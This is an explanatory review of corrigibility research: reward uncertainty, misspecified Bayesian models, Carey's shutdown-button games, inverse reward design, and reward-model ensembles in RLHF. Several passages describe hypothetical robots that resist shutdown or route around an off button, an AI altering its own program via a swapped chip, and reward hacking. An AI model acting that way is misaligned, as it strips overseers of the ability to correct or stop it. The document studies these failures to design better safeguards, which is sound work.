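Russell's other objection concerns the wrong prior. In his view, Yudkowsky's side describes an AI that is 100% certain of a terrible reward, which could happen only if a designer gave every better reward zero probability. Even if the prior left out the true reward but included one that was 0.1% different, people would get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. In the garden example, that would be 9.99 before subtracting the loss from learning, compared with 6 if the owner works alone.

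This depends on what the 0.1% measures. Russell measures how much people lose when the AI maximises the slightly wrong reward, so the loss is small by definition. Astral Codex Ten, which says the argument applies even to a 0.1% error, means a difference between the reward functions themselves, and a small difference of that kind can be disastrous. Suppose an AI has learned the right scores for 999 of 1,000 possible plans, the best of which is worth 10, but gives the last plan a score of 11 when it is worth −100. The AI will choose the last plan because it has the highest score.

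Yudkowsky thinks every learning rule anyone can currently state would lead to an outcome like this, with an average reward so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He doesn't prove this in the exchange, and Russell doesn't prove that a weak prior will converge close enough to the truth. Astral Codex Ten identifies their central disagreement as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

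They also disagree about how much a learning rule achieves. Russell considers it real progress, like writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But the rule wouldn't make an AI accept shutdown. If the rule were perfect, nobody would need to stop the AI, and if a line were missing, the AI wouldn't let anyone restore it.

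All of this assumes that designers can make an AI pursue what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that this is a difficult open problem, and proposes a method that can be applied to any goal. Yudkowsky says that developers can train systems to pursue simple goals in well-defined artificial environments, but that nobody knows how to make one pursue actual paperclips and not just webcam images of them. Russell answers that this is a limit of deep learning, which future systems might combine with methods that are easier to program.

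### Whether the learning will be good enough in time

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts the argument but draws the narrower conclusion that uncertainty about the reward doesn't remove the need for a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they doubted that anyone would find such a procedure and wanted a way to manage without one, which Christiano thinks reward uncertainty can't provide.

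He still sees room for optimism if AIs have much left to learn. But he doubts that uncertainty addresses the worst dangers. If an AI killed everyone, it probably wouldn't be because it was unsure whether people would mind.

Based on a conversation with Russell, Christiano thinks Russell expects that cognitive science may keep up with AI, so that people always have a model of human preferences good enough for the AIs of the day. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AIs do much of the cognitive science.

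Russell's public statements are less specific. In 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he suggests that machines could build a general prior about human preferences by reading books, which are full of people's choices and motives, and then refine it for each person they work with. He would allow machines a great deal of autonomy if people had what he calls "mathematical trust" that the machines were working only in people's interests. So he doesn't regard the end of deference as a failure if that trust is justified. He also says his principles aren't enough to guarantee safety. One loophole is that the theory treats an AI's program as separate from the world, but a real AI could change its own program by getting someone to replace a chip.

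For advances in cognitive science to help, better models of people would have to arrive before the AI was capable of refusing them. Reading more books improves an AI's beliefs within the model of people it already has, but a discovery in cognitive science may require a different model, which the designers would have to install. An AI that expects to finish learning with its current model has a reason to resist the replacement, much as the garden robot resisted shutdown to get an answer that was almost ten years away.

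## When the posterior settles on a wrong reward

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely an AI is to end up certain of a wrong reward. An agent that follows Bayes' rule perfectly can become certain of one just by collecting evidence, because it divides all its probability among its hypotheses and leaves none for the possibility that they are all false. If the hypotheses don't include the true reward or how people actually behave (misspecification), more evidence usually makes the agent nearly certain of whichever false hypothesis predicts best.

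### How a false hypothesis wins

Suppose a household robot suggests jobs to its owner, who approves 70% of them. The robot has two hypotheses, one predicting 90% approval and the other 60%, and gives them equal odds at the start. Each approval multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 2/3 (0.6 divided by 0.9), and each refusal multiplies them by 4 (0.4 divided by 0.1). After 70 approvals and 30 refusals, the odds are about 540,000 to 1 in favour of the 60% hypothesis, which is false because the true rate is 70%.

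Statisticians measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth by its Kullback-Leibler divergence. If an outcome x has true probability p(x) and the hypothesis gives it probability q(x), the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

summed over all the outcomes. It is zero if the hypothesis gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. For the 90% hypothesis it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154 nats, and for the 60% hypothesis it is about 0.022. The difference, about 0.132 nats, is what each answer adds on average to the logarithm of the odds. Over 100 answers that comes to 13.2, and e^13.2 is about 540,000.

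After 100 answers, ordinary variation can still change the odds by a factor of several thousand in either direction, and the 90% hypothesis is ahead about 5% of the time. But the average log odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis grow in proportion to the number of answers, while the variation grows only with the square root of that number, so the 60% hypothesis eventually wins.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior narrows onto a limited set of hypotheses even when the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved for a much wider class of models that it concentrates near the hypotheses with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, because those make the data most probable. This result needs some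 technical conditions, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where it isn't enough for the prior to put some probability close to the best hypothesis.

Berk also found that the posterior may never settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. If the robot's higher hypothesis predicted about 79% approval instead of 90%, the two hypotheses would be equally close to the true 70%, and the log odds between them would drift up and down at random. After 1,000 answers, the robot would more likely than not favor one of them by at least 1,000 to 1, and much later it might favor the other just as strongly.

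An agent with a misspecified model can also be overconfident when its estimate converges to the true value. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives an example in which the model assumes the wrong amount of noise. If a robot averages its owner's ratings, and the ratings vary three times as much as it assumes, the range to which it gives 95% probability contains the true average only about 49% of the time. More ratings narrow the range but don't make it more likely to contain the true average.

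Some modelling mistakes do little damage. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a model that assumes errors follow a bell curve can still learn the right relationship between two quantities even when they don't. But Kullback-Leibler divergence measures only how well a hypothesis predicts what people do, so a reward learner can settle on a hypothesis that predicts people's answers fairly well and is still disastrous to act on.

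### Refusals that look like mistakes

Suppose the robot's job is to clear boxes out of the house. Ordinary boxes, which make up 70% of the total, are worth +1 to clear. The rest hold family papers and are worth −6 to clear. The owner never makes a mistake, so they approve every ordinary box and refuse every box of papers.

The robot has no feature for what is inside a box, so each of its hypotheses gives every box the same value. It assumes that the owner is noisily rational with β = 1. Its three hypotheses are that clearing a box is worth 2.2, 0.4 or −2.2, which predict approval rates of 90%, 60% and 10%. It starts with equal probabilities for the three, and the owner approves 70% of the boxes the robot asks about.

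| Answers so far | Worth 2.2 | Worth 0.4 | Worth −2.2 | Δ, by the robot's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 21% | 79% | 0.003% | −0.17 |
| 100 | 0.0002% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | −0.16 |

At first the robot has a good reason to ask. After ten answers it prefers not to ask, because it has practically ruled out the possibility that clearing boxes is harmful. After 100 answers it is sure that clearing any box is worth 0.4, so it has to treat all 30 refusals as human error. It expected 40 such errors, so it thinks the owner has been fairly careful.

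The robot now expects 0.41 from clearing a box without asking and 0.24 from asking first, so it no longer has a reason to use the owner's judgement, even though that judgement is as good as it was on the first day. In fact, clearing without asking is worth −1.1 on average, and asking is worth 0.7.

The owner would have to refuse about 120 boxes in a row before the robot had a reason to ask again, and a robot that has stopped asking receives few refusals. Designers can temper the posterior, which weakens every update, but this only delays settling on the wrong reward unless they also change the hypotheses.

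### Carey's games

In the boxes example, the robot starts cautious and loses its caution as it learns. Carey shows that a programming error can remove the caution from the start. Carey's games use a version of the supervision model in which the robot's reward function may differ from the human's.

In the first game, the robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. So the risky route is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human orders one of the routes, and the robot assumes the human makes a mistake less than 1% of the time.

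In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky route is worth 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, so the risky route looks better than the safe one whatever θ is. The robot treats an order to take the safe route as a mistake that is equally unlikely for both values of θ, so it learns nothing from the order. It still has the right prior over θ and is still uncertain about θ, but no value of θ would make it change course.

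The sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases. The loss is then 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The human can get at most 2 in the other 95%, which is not enough to make up for this loss. Even with the best possible orders, the game is worth about −1.05.

Carey then adds a shutdown button that the human can press once the robot has set off on the risky route. Shutting down is worth 0.

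| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does when θ = 1 | Can the human expect a positive result? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Carries on, for −50 | No |
| The programmers hard-code it to obey | Shuts down, for 0 | Yes |
| Hard-coded, but it can go round the button | Goes round, for −50 | No |
| As above, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, for 0 | No, because a sound robot shuts down too |
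| As above, but shutting down pays what carrying on would, and going round loses 0.01 | Shuts down, for 0 | Yes |
| The same, but going round gains 0.01 | Goes round, for −50 | No |

The button makes no difference if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the robot estimates that carrying on is worth at least 2. With hard-coded shutdown, the human can order the safe route every time and press the button if the robot takes the risky one. A sound robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

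This protection disappears if the robot can reach the same outcome without passing the point where the button works. Carey explains that the robot goes around because a human who sometimes errs might press the button, and avoiding it guarantees what the robot thinks is the full reward. The result is then −2.5 again. If the robot is rewarded for shutting down, the robots without the error also shut down and do nothing useful. If that reward exactly equals what the robot expects from carrying on, the robot is indifferent to the button, so any tiny gain or loss from the detour decides what it does. In practice, a robot might find another use for the button's parts, which could be a large enough gain.

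The 10% and the loss of 50 are made-up numbers, so the games can't show how common such failures would be. But they show that uncertainty about θ protects people only if the robot interprets θ correctly. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers could verify by itself, so that the button would work even if the reward function or prior contained errors. The module would have to override the robot's other decisions, and the robot would need a slight incentive to keep it, even with many kinds of error elsewhere. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

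### A robot that no move can correct

A robot with the wrong model of how people act can also be beyond correction, even when the true reward is among its hypotheses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* demonstrates this with a game where a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The person wants either a squat shape or a tall one. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left to place. The squat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

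The robot reads the person's moves literally, as the moves of someone building alone. Someone who wants the squat shape would put the next block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could put it in either place, so the robot expects them to choose the side half the time. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds on squat. If the robot's prior for squat is b, its posterior is at most

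2b / (1 + b).

This limit is the inference ceiling. Assuming that the person makes fewer mistakes brings the posterior closer to the ceiling but not past it, because even a perfect builder who wants the tall shape might start at the side.

If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2. So if the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its belief on tall and the person wants squat, the result is the tall shape whichever move the person makes. If they put their block at the side, the robot still thinks tall is more likely and puts its own on top. If they put theirs on top, the robot takes this as proof that they want tall and adds its own at the side.

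The robot would eventually correct its belief if the game went on long enough. Suppose its prior for squat is 1% and the person repeats the task with the same goal. The robot would build the wrong shape six times before the seventh block at the side raised its belief in squat above 50%. These mistakes are tolerable with toy blocks, but even the first would be much worse if it were expensive or impossible to undo.

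The ceiling appears whenever a best move for the true goal is also a best move for some other goal. If the true goal has k best moves, all of which are among the alternative's m best moves, then seeing one of them multiplies the odds of the true goal against the alternative by at most m/k. When m and k are equal, the robot learns nothing from the move about which of the two goals is the true one.

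### Reading moves as signals

The proposed fix is for the robot to treat each of the person's moves as a message. The robot works out what the person would do if they expected a literal robot to respond, and it allows for occasional mistakes by that imagined robot.

A person who wants the tall shape now has a slight reason to start on top rather than at the side, because a block on top rules out squat and makes the literal robot a little less likely to spoil the tall shape afterwards. A perfectly rational person who wants tall would therefore always start on top. A block at the side then shows that the person wants squat, so the robot can be certain of the person's goal after one move. The person can now get either shape, whatever prior the robot started with.

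The proof needs three conditions. The person must be almost perfectly rational, each goal must have signalling moves that no other goal shares, and signalling must not reduce the reward. The block game meets the last two. The first is demanding because the robot may have to infer the goal from a tiny difference in reward between moves. With a 1% prior for squat and an imagined robot with β = 1, someone who wants the tall shape gains only about 0.017, out of a possible reward of 2, by starting on top. For a block at the side to convince the robot that squat is more likely, the robot must model the person with a β below about 0.004. At β = 0.1, which still describes a very careful person, the block multiplies the odds of squat by about 2.2, compared with a limit of 2 for the literal robot.

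If the robot assumed that people are this precise, it would misread anyone who isn't. Suppose 20% of people want squat and 80% want tall, and the robot knows this. The average rewards are as follows.

| | Person moves as if alone | Person moves to signal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reads moves literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot reads moves as signals | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The loss comes from people who want the tall shape, don't know about the code, and happen to start at the side. The robot becomes certain that they want the squat one.

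*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that this pattern holds in every game where the two players share a payoff. Pairing a literal person with a robot that reads signals into their moves never does better than any of the other three pairings. This follows because the signal-reading robot is the best partner for someone who signals, the literal robot is the best partner for someone who doesn't, and a person who signals to a literal robot does at least as well as one who acts as if alone.

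They also tested the two kinds of robot on the recorded moves of 60 people crossing a grid where tiles of some colours lost them points. Some people had a reason to teach, because they earned a bonus if a learner who watched them later did well. The signal-reading robot did worst with people who weren't teaching. Even with people who were teaching, it was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that this was because people vary in how much they teach. Estimating how much each person was teaching made no difference to the robot's accuracy.

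*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that reading moves as signals makes the robot more responsive to people even when its model of them is inaccurate. This is a fair point about control, since someone who knows the code can get either shape from the signal-reading robot but may have no way to get the squat one from the literal robot. It's less reassuring for people who don't know there is a code, and the experiment suggests that even people who are trying to teach don't follow one closely enough.

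### Noticing that nothing fits

In all these failures, it would help if the robot could notice that its hypotheses are bad. The posterior can't show this, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another. In the first example, 70 approvals out of 100 made the 60% hypothesis 540,000 times as likely as its rival. But if the true rate were 60%, 70 or more approvals would occur only about 2.5% of the time. Testing the 60% hypothesis on its own would therefore start to cast doubt on it just as its posterior probability approached 1.

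Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues built such a test in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) for a robot arm that learns from people's pushes. In their example, a person pushes the arm away from their body while it is carrying a cup. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, and the push also happens to change the cup's height, so an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup nearer the table.

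Their robot instead treats the person's noise level, β, as something to estimate. It calculates the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the features it knows by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push, u. The estimate is

β = 2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) / k,

where ‖u‖ is the size of the push and k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it almost straight down, so β will be small. A hard sideways push is a very inefficient way to lower a cup, so β will be large, and the robot concludes that the person probably meant something else. The less likely it is that the robot's features explain the push, the less it learns from it.

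A study with 12 people compared this robot with an ordinary learner. The two did about equally well when they had a feature for what people were correcting. When neither had one, the robot that estimated noise ended up closer to the desired behaviour, and people reported less unintended learning. In that case, the method stops the robot from learning something else by mistake, but it can't teach the robot what the person wanted.

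*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it correctly inferred that none of the rewards it could represent explained their demonstrations.

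Then the researchers changed the starting position, so that some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From those demonstrations, the robot became confident that people cared about the laptop, which fit the data well but was wrong. It would then have protected the laptop, and protected the person only when the same path avoided both.

The check can also raise false alarms. The robot expected anyone who wanted the cup near the table to lower it immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the reward clearly.

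Bobu and colleagues describe a more basic limit, which also weakened the trial period. The more rewards a robot can represent, the more easily one of them will explain any particular action, with a little human noise accounting for any mismatch. Only a lot of varied evidence can show that no single reward explains everything. The robot clearing boxes has the same problem. If it had a hypothesis that every box was worth 0.85, that hypothesis would predict exactly 70% approval, and a test of the overall rate would never detect an error. The only evidence of the error would be that the owner always refuses boxes of papers, and the robot has no feature that would let it detect this pattern.

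Detecting a poor fit also doesn't make a robot defer. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification. But if the robot is doing a job and the person only steps in occasionally, they say it may be appropriate for the robot to dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on. That prevents it from learning the wrong lesson, but the correction may have been the only warning it would get. In the off-switch game, too, a robot that found someone's choices unintelligible would treat them as close to random and stop waiting for them. Designers who want a poor fit to lead to deference have to add a separate rule, such as the trial period's rule that the robot keep obeying.

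A robot could also look for gaps in what it has learned and ask about them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on the observation that people who care about something tend to keep it steady from one demonstration to the next. If the distance to the laptop varies a lot, either the person doesn't care about it or they were too busy keeping the cup upright to show that they do. The robot tells the person that it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, the robot learned the reward better with these targeted requests than with random ones. However, it can ask only about features already on its list, so the robot clearing boxes might ask whether their size or weight mattered but not what was in them.

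## Confidence about situations the data never covered

The robot clearing boxes was wrong about something it handled every day. An agent can also be right about everything in its data and still be wrong about something new, while being just as confident. This is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

### The variance at a new state

As in the supervision model, let a state with features φ be worth θ · φ, where θ holds the weights. If the agent's posterior over θ is a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, its variance for the reward at that state is

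φᵀΣφ.

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each weight, and the other entries hold the covariances between weights. The variance of the reward at a state is large when the state has a lot of some feature whose weight the data barely constrain.

A robot that vacuums rooms models its reward as a weighted sum of two features. The first is 1 whenever it vacuums, and the second is 1 if someone is asleep in the room. The weights have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The owner has rated the robot's work 99 times, with noise variance 1, all for rooms where nobody was asleep. Each rating adds 1 to the precision (the inverse of the variance) of the first weight, so its precision has risen from 1 to 100 and its variance has fallen to 0.01. The ratings contain no information about the second weight, so its variance is still 1.

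One afternoon the robot finds someone asleep on the sofa. The variance for vacuuming that room is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. For a robot whose model leaves out the second feature, this is a room like any other, and the variance is 0.01. Suppose the ratings put the mean of the first weight at 0.5:

| | Model with both features | Model without the second |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of vacuuming | 0.5 | 0.5 |
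| Variance | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that vacuuming is harmful | 31% | 0.00003% |
| Δ, if the owner never errs | 0.20 | 0.000000005 |

If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.01, the robot with the correct model asks, while the robot whose model is missing a feature starts vacuuming. Milli and colleagues found that missing features make a robot less obedient, and here the missing feature also removes the robot's reason to ask.

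Another 9,900 ratings of rooms without sleepers would lower the correct model's variance only from 1.01 to 1.0001, while a single rating of vacuuming around a sleeper would halve it. The right data can therefore remove this uncertainty, unlike uncertainty between rewards that fit all possible data equally well. In the smaller model, the same 9,900 ratings would cut the variance from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the robot would become even surer about sleepers without having encountered one.

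The correct model's caution comes entirely from its prior. If the designer had given the second weight a prior variance of 0.01, the robot would have been almost as confident as the robot whose model omits the second feature.

### A stated reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function by hand also has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the environments the designer was thinking of. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If θ holds the true weights and θ̃ the written ones, then

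P(θ̃ | θ) ∝ exp(θ · φ̃ / β),

where φ̃ is the average feature totals of a robot that follows θ̃ in the training environment, and β is the designer's noise level. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back from θ̃ to a posterior over θ.

If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is 0 whatever reward the designer wrote. The written reward then gives no information about the true weight on lava, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. Even if the designer left the lava weight at zero, the robot doesn't conclude that lava is harmless.

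The exact calculation is intractable because it compares θ̃ with every other reward the designer might have written. In one approximation, the robot learns as if it had watched 1/β demonstrations of the behaviour θ̃ produces in training. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), notes that the true reward need not be one the designer could have written.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer wanted the robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the task:

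| What the robot perceives | How lava can mislead it |
|---|---|
| A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | The written reward has no penalty for lava |
| Two sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| 50 raw measurements | A reward fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target gives lava an arbitrary score |
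| The output of a classifier for dirt, grass and target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

In the simple versions with indicators, the robot that treated the reward as evidence reliably avoided the lava, while one that took it literally often drove in. The results were similar with raw measurements, although the robot had no ready-made indicator for lava. Both robots did worse with the classifier. The literal robot did worse because there was a fairly high chance that the classifier would mistake at least one lava cell on a map for the target. The other robot had to find a weighted sum of features that matched behaviour planned on already classified terrain, and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. Finding the weighted sum is much easier when the written reward is itself a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

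The variance formula explains the version with two sensors. Suppose the data are 99 noisy ratings of states where both sensors report the target. These ratings determine the sum of the two weights but not each weight individually, so the variance is 0.01 where both sensors report the target and 0.50 where only one does.

Uncertainty alone would not have kept the robot out of the lava. It had no one to ask, and a robot that can't learn any more does best by acting on the average reward. If the prior for lava is centred on zero, such a robot treats lava as harmless and takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of possible weights from the posterior and score each step using the sampled weights that rated it lowest.

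Planning for the worst sampled reward also keeps the robot away from good things it has never seen, such as a pot of gold. The rule needs a reference point, because which reward counts as worst depends on where zero is set. If the designer sets the value of standing still to zero, the robot moves only if moving is better under every sampled reward. The version that worked best in the researchers' tests used the average features of the training environment as its zero. The researchers expect that using the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions will be better than using it to avoid everything new.

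Inverse reward design still depends on features that distinguish lava from other terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. No weighted sum of those three values is likely to match what the designer wants, so the robot could again be confident but wrong about lava.

### What a neural network does with an input it has never seen

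*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves a result for neural networks that closely matches the vacuuming example. If an input is zero throughout training, and the prior treats its weight as independent of the others, the exact posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. For example, the corner pixels in a standard set of handwritten digits are always black, so the data provide no information about their weights.

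Ordinary training doesn't keep this uncertainty, because it searches for a single best setting of the weights. A penalty on large weights pushes any weight that doesn't help fit the data to zero, so the network ignores the corner pixels even when they light up. An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately, usually has the same problem. If ten networks all ignore the sleeper on the sofa, they will agree with one another.

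Izmailov and colleagues were concerned with accuracy rather than caution, and the exact posterior was often less accurate. A close approximation to it correctly classified 44% of heavily pixelated photographs, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network, although it was more than five percentage points better on clean ones. Their remedy, a prior with little variance in directions where the training data never vary, made the networks more accurate on most kinds of corrupted image. But in the vacuuming robot, the same prior would remove the uncertainty about sleepers.

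A classifier should ignore pixelation because it has nothing to do with what a photograph shows, but a sleeping person matters a great deal to whether a robot should vacuum. The training data look the same in both cases because the feature never varied, so someone has to decide in advance which unfamiliar features might matter.

### Ensembles of reward models

In RLHF, a neural network called the reward model is fitted to people's judgements. The language model is then trained towards whatever answers the reward model scores highest, including answers unlike any that people judged. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

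Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent this with five reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of people to measure the "true" reward. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple λ of their variance. If four models give an answer 2 and one gives it −3, the average is 1 and the variance is 4. With λ = 0.5 the answer scores −1, so one model's low score is enough to make the answer unattractive.

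When the system picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, neither using the ensemble's lowest score nor penalising variance led to over-optimisation. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, ensembles performed up to about 75% better than single reward models, though simply averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for diverging from the original language model. Without an ensemble, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

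Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got a less encouraging result with human preference data. For each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, they fine-tuned each of five separately pretrained networks five times, producing 25 reward models. These 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For example, the mid-sized models for judging summaries averaged 69.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

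Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more and gave overly high scores to outputs the others favoured. Ensembles with separate pretraining therefore worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, like the ones Coste and colleagues used, but separate pretraining takes far more compute. Even with separate pretraining, all members of an ensemble shared some errors. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats.

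Disagreement among models misses the errors they share. Suppose each model's error has variance 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.9. The average of five models then has an expected squared error of 0.92, but the variance among the five scores averages only 0.1. Adding more models can't reduce the expected squared error below 0.9. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the language model trained with it converges to the one that the ensemble members' shared, biased average would produce.

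Disagreement within an ensemble can also be a poor guide to which answers people should check. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, in which having people label the cases where an ensemble was most uncertain worked no better than having them label random cases. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and its members had all started from the same language model.

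Larger networks may make this worse. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that when each member of an ensemble is an average of many networks, the members become nearly identical and hardly disagree, even far from the data. Kirsch suspects that a wide network internally acts like such an average. In experiments with digit classifiers, wider networks disagreed less, including on pictures of clothing, which they had never seen, while their accuracy on digits stayed about the same. Splitting a trained network into parts recovered some of the lost disagreement, but this doesn't prove that internal averaging caused the loss.

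The wider classifiers were still slightly better at telling clothes from digits, because disagreement fell everywhere but stayed higher on the clothes. A filter that flags the 5% of inputs with the most disagreement would therefore still work. But an agent that compares Δ with a fixed penalty for asking relies on the size of its uncertainty, so it could stop asking altogether when disagreement falls. These were image classifiers, and the effect may differ in reward models.

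Recent work tries to measure unfamiliarity more directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) subtracts a penalty based on

√(hᵀC⁻¹h),

where h describes an answer by the reward model's internal features, measured from a reference point, and C is the covariance of those features before reinforcement learning. The penalty is large in directions where the earlier answers varied little, much as φᵀΣφ is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises answers that look atypical. It trains the penalty only on school mathematics problems and tests it on harder mathematics and on general reasoning, so the measure of unfamiliarity has to cope with unfamiliar inputs too.

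*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing the single score with a distribution over rewards, and derives the training score from that distribution. This is a principled way to use uncertainty, but a distribution that is narrow where it should be wide will still produce a confident score. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating the uncertainty, says that researchers have barely explored the theory of how this uncertainty arises in reward models.

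Caution at one stage of training can also make the next stage less safe. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that first learn from fixed data, under a penalty for straying from a reference model, and then continue learning online. Contrary to what developers would expect, a stronger penalty in the first stage amplified reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward model) in the second stage when unfamiliar outputs were driving it.

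### Asking whenever a state is unfamiliar

An agent can also decide when to ask for help without estimating a reward. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor to show it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding one is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor.

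Their first result is that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks on an ever smaller share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the steps fall in sections where the agent has never asked, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong guess in this construction carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after some 450,000 of them, the chance that the agent has avoided a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

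Two assumptions make the problem solvable. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Second, what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. This means that using the mentor's action from state x′ in state x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states, for some fixed L.

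At each step, the algorithm then works like this:

1. A learner that imitates the mentor proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its record of earlier unfamiliar states for the nearest one where the mentor took that action.
3. If even that state is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks, does what the mentor does, and adds the state to its record.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks now and then at random, so that the learner keeps improving.

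The learner makes few mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm each can do. As the number of steps grows, the total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks. Asking fades here too, but only in situations the mentor has covered, and the agent asks again when it reaches an unfamiliar state.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents whose actions affect later situations and who also need to earn reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even though some actions are irreversible and the environment is never reset. If the mentor is mediocre, the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well.

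The guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complex. After T steps, the limit on the share of steps with a question is roughly T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Leaving out constants, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
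| 50 | 87% | 10^204 |

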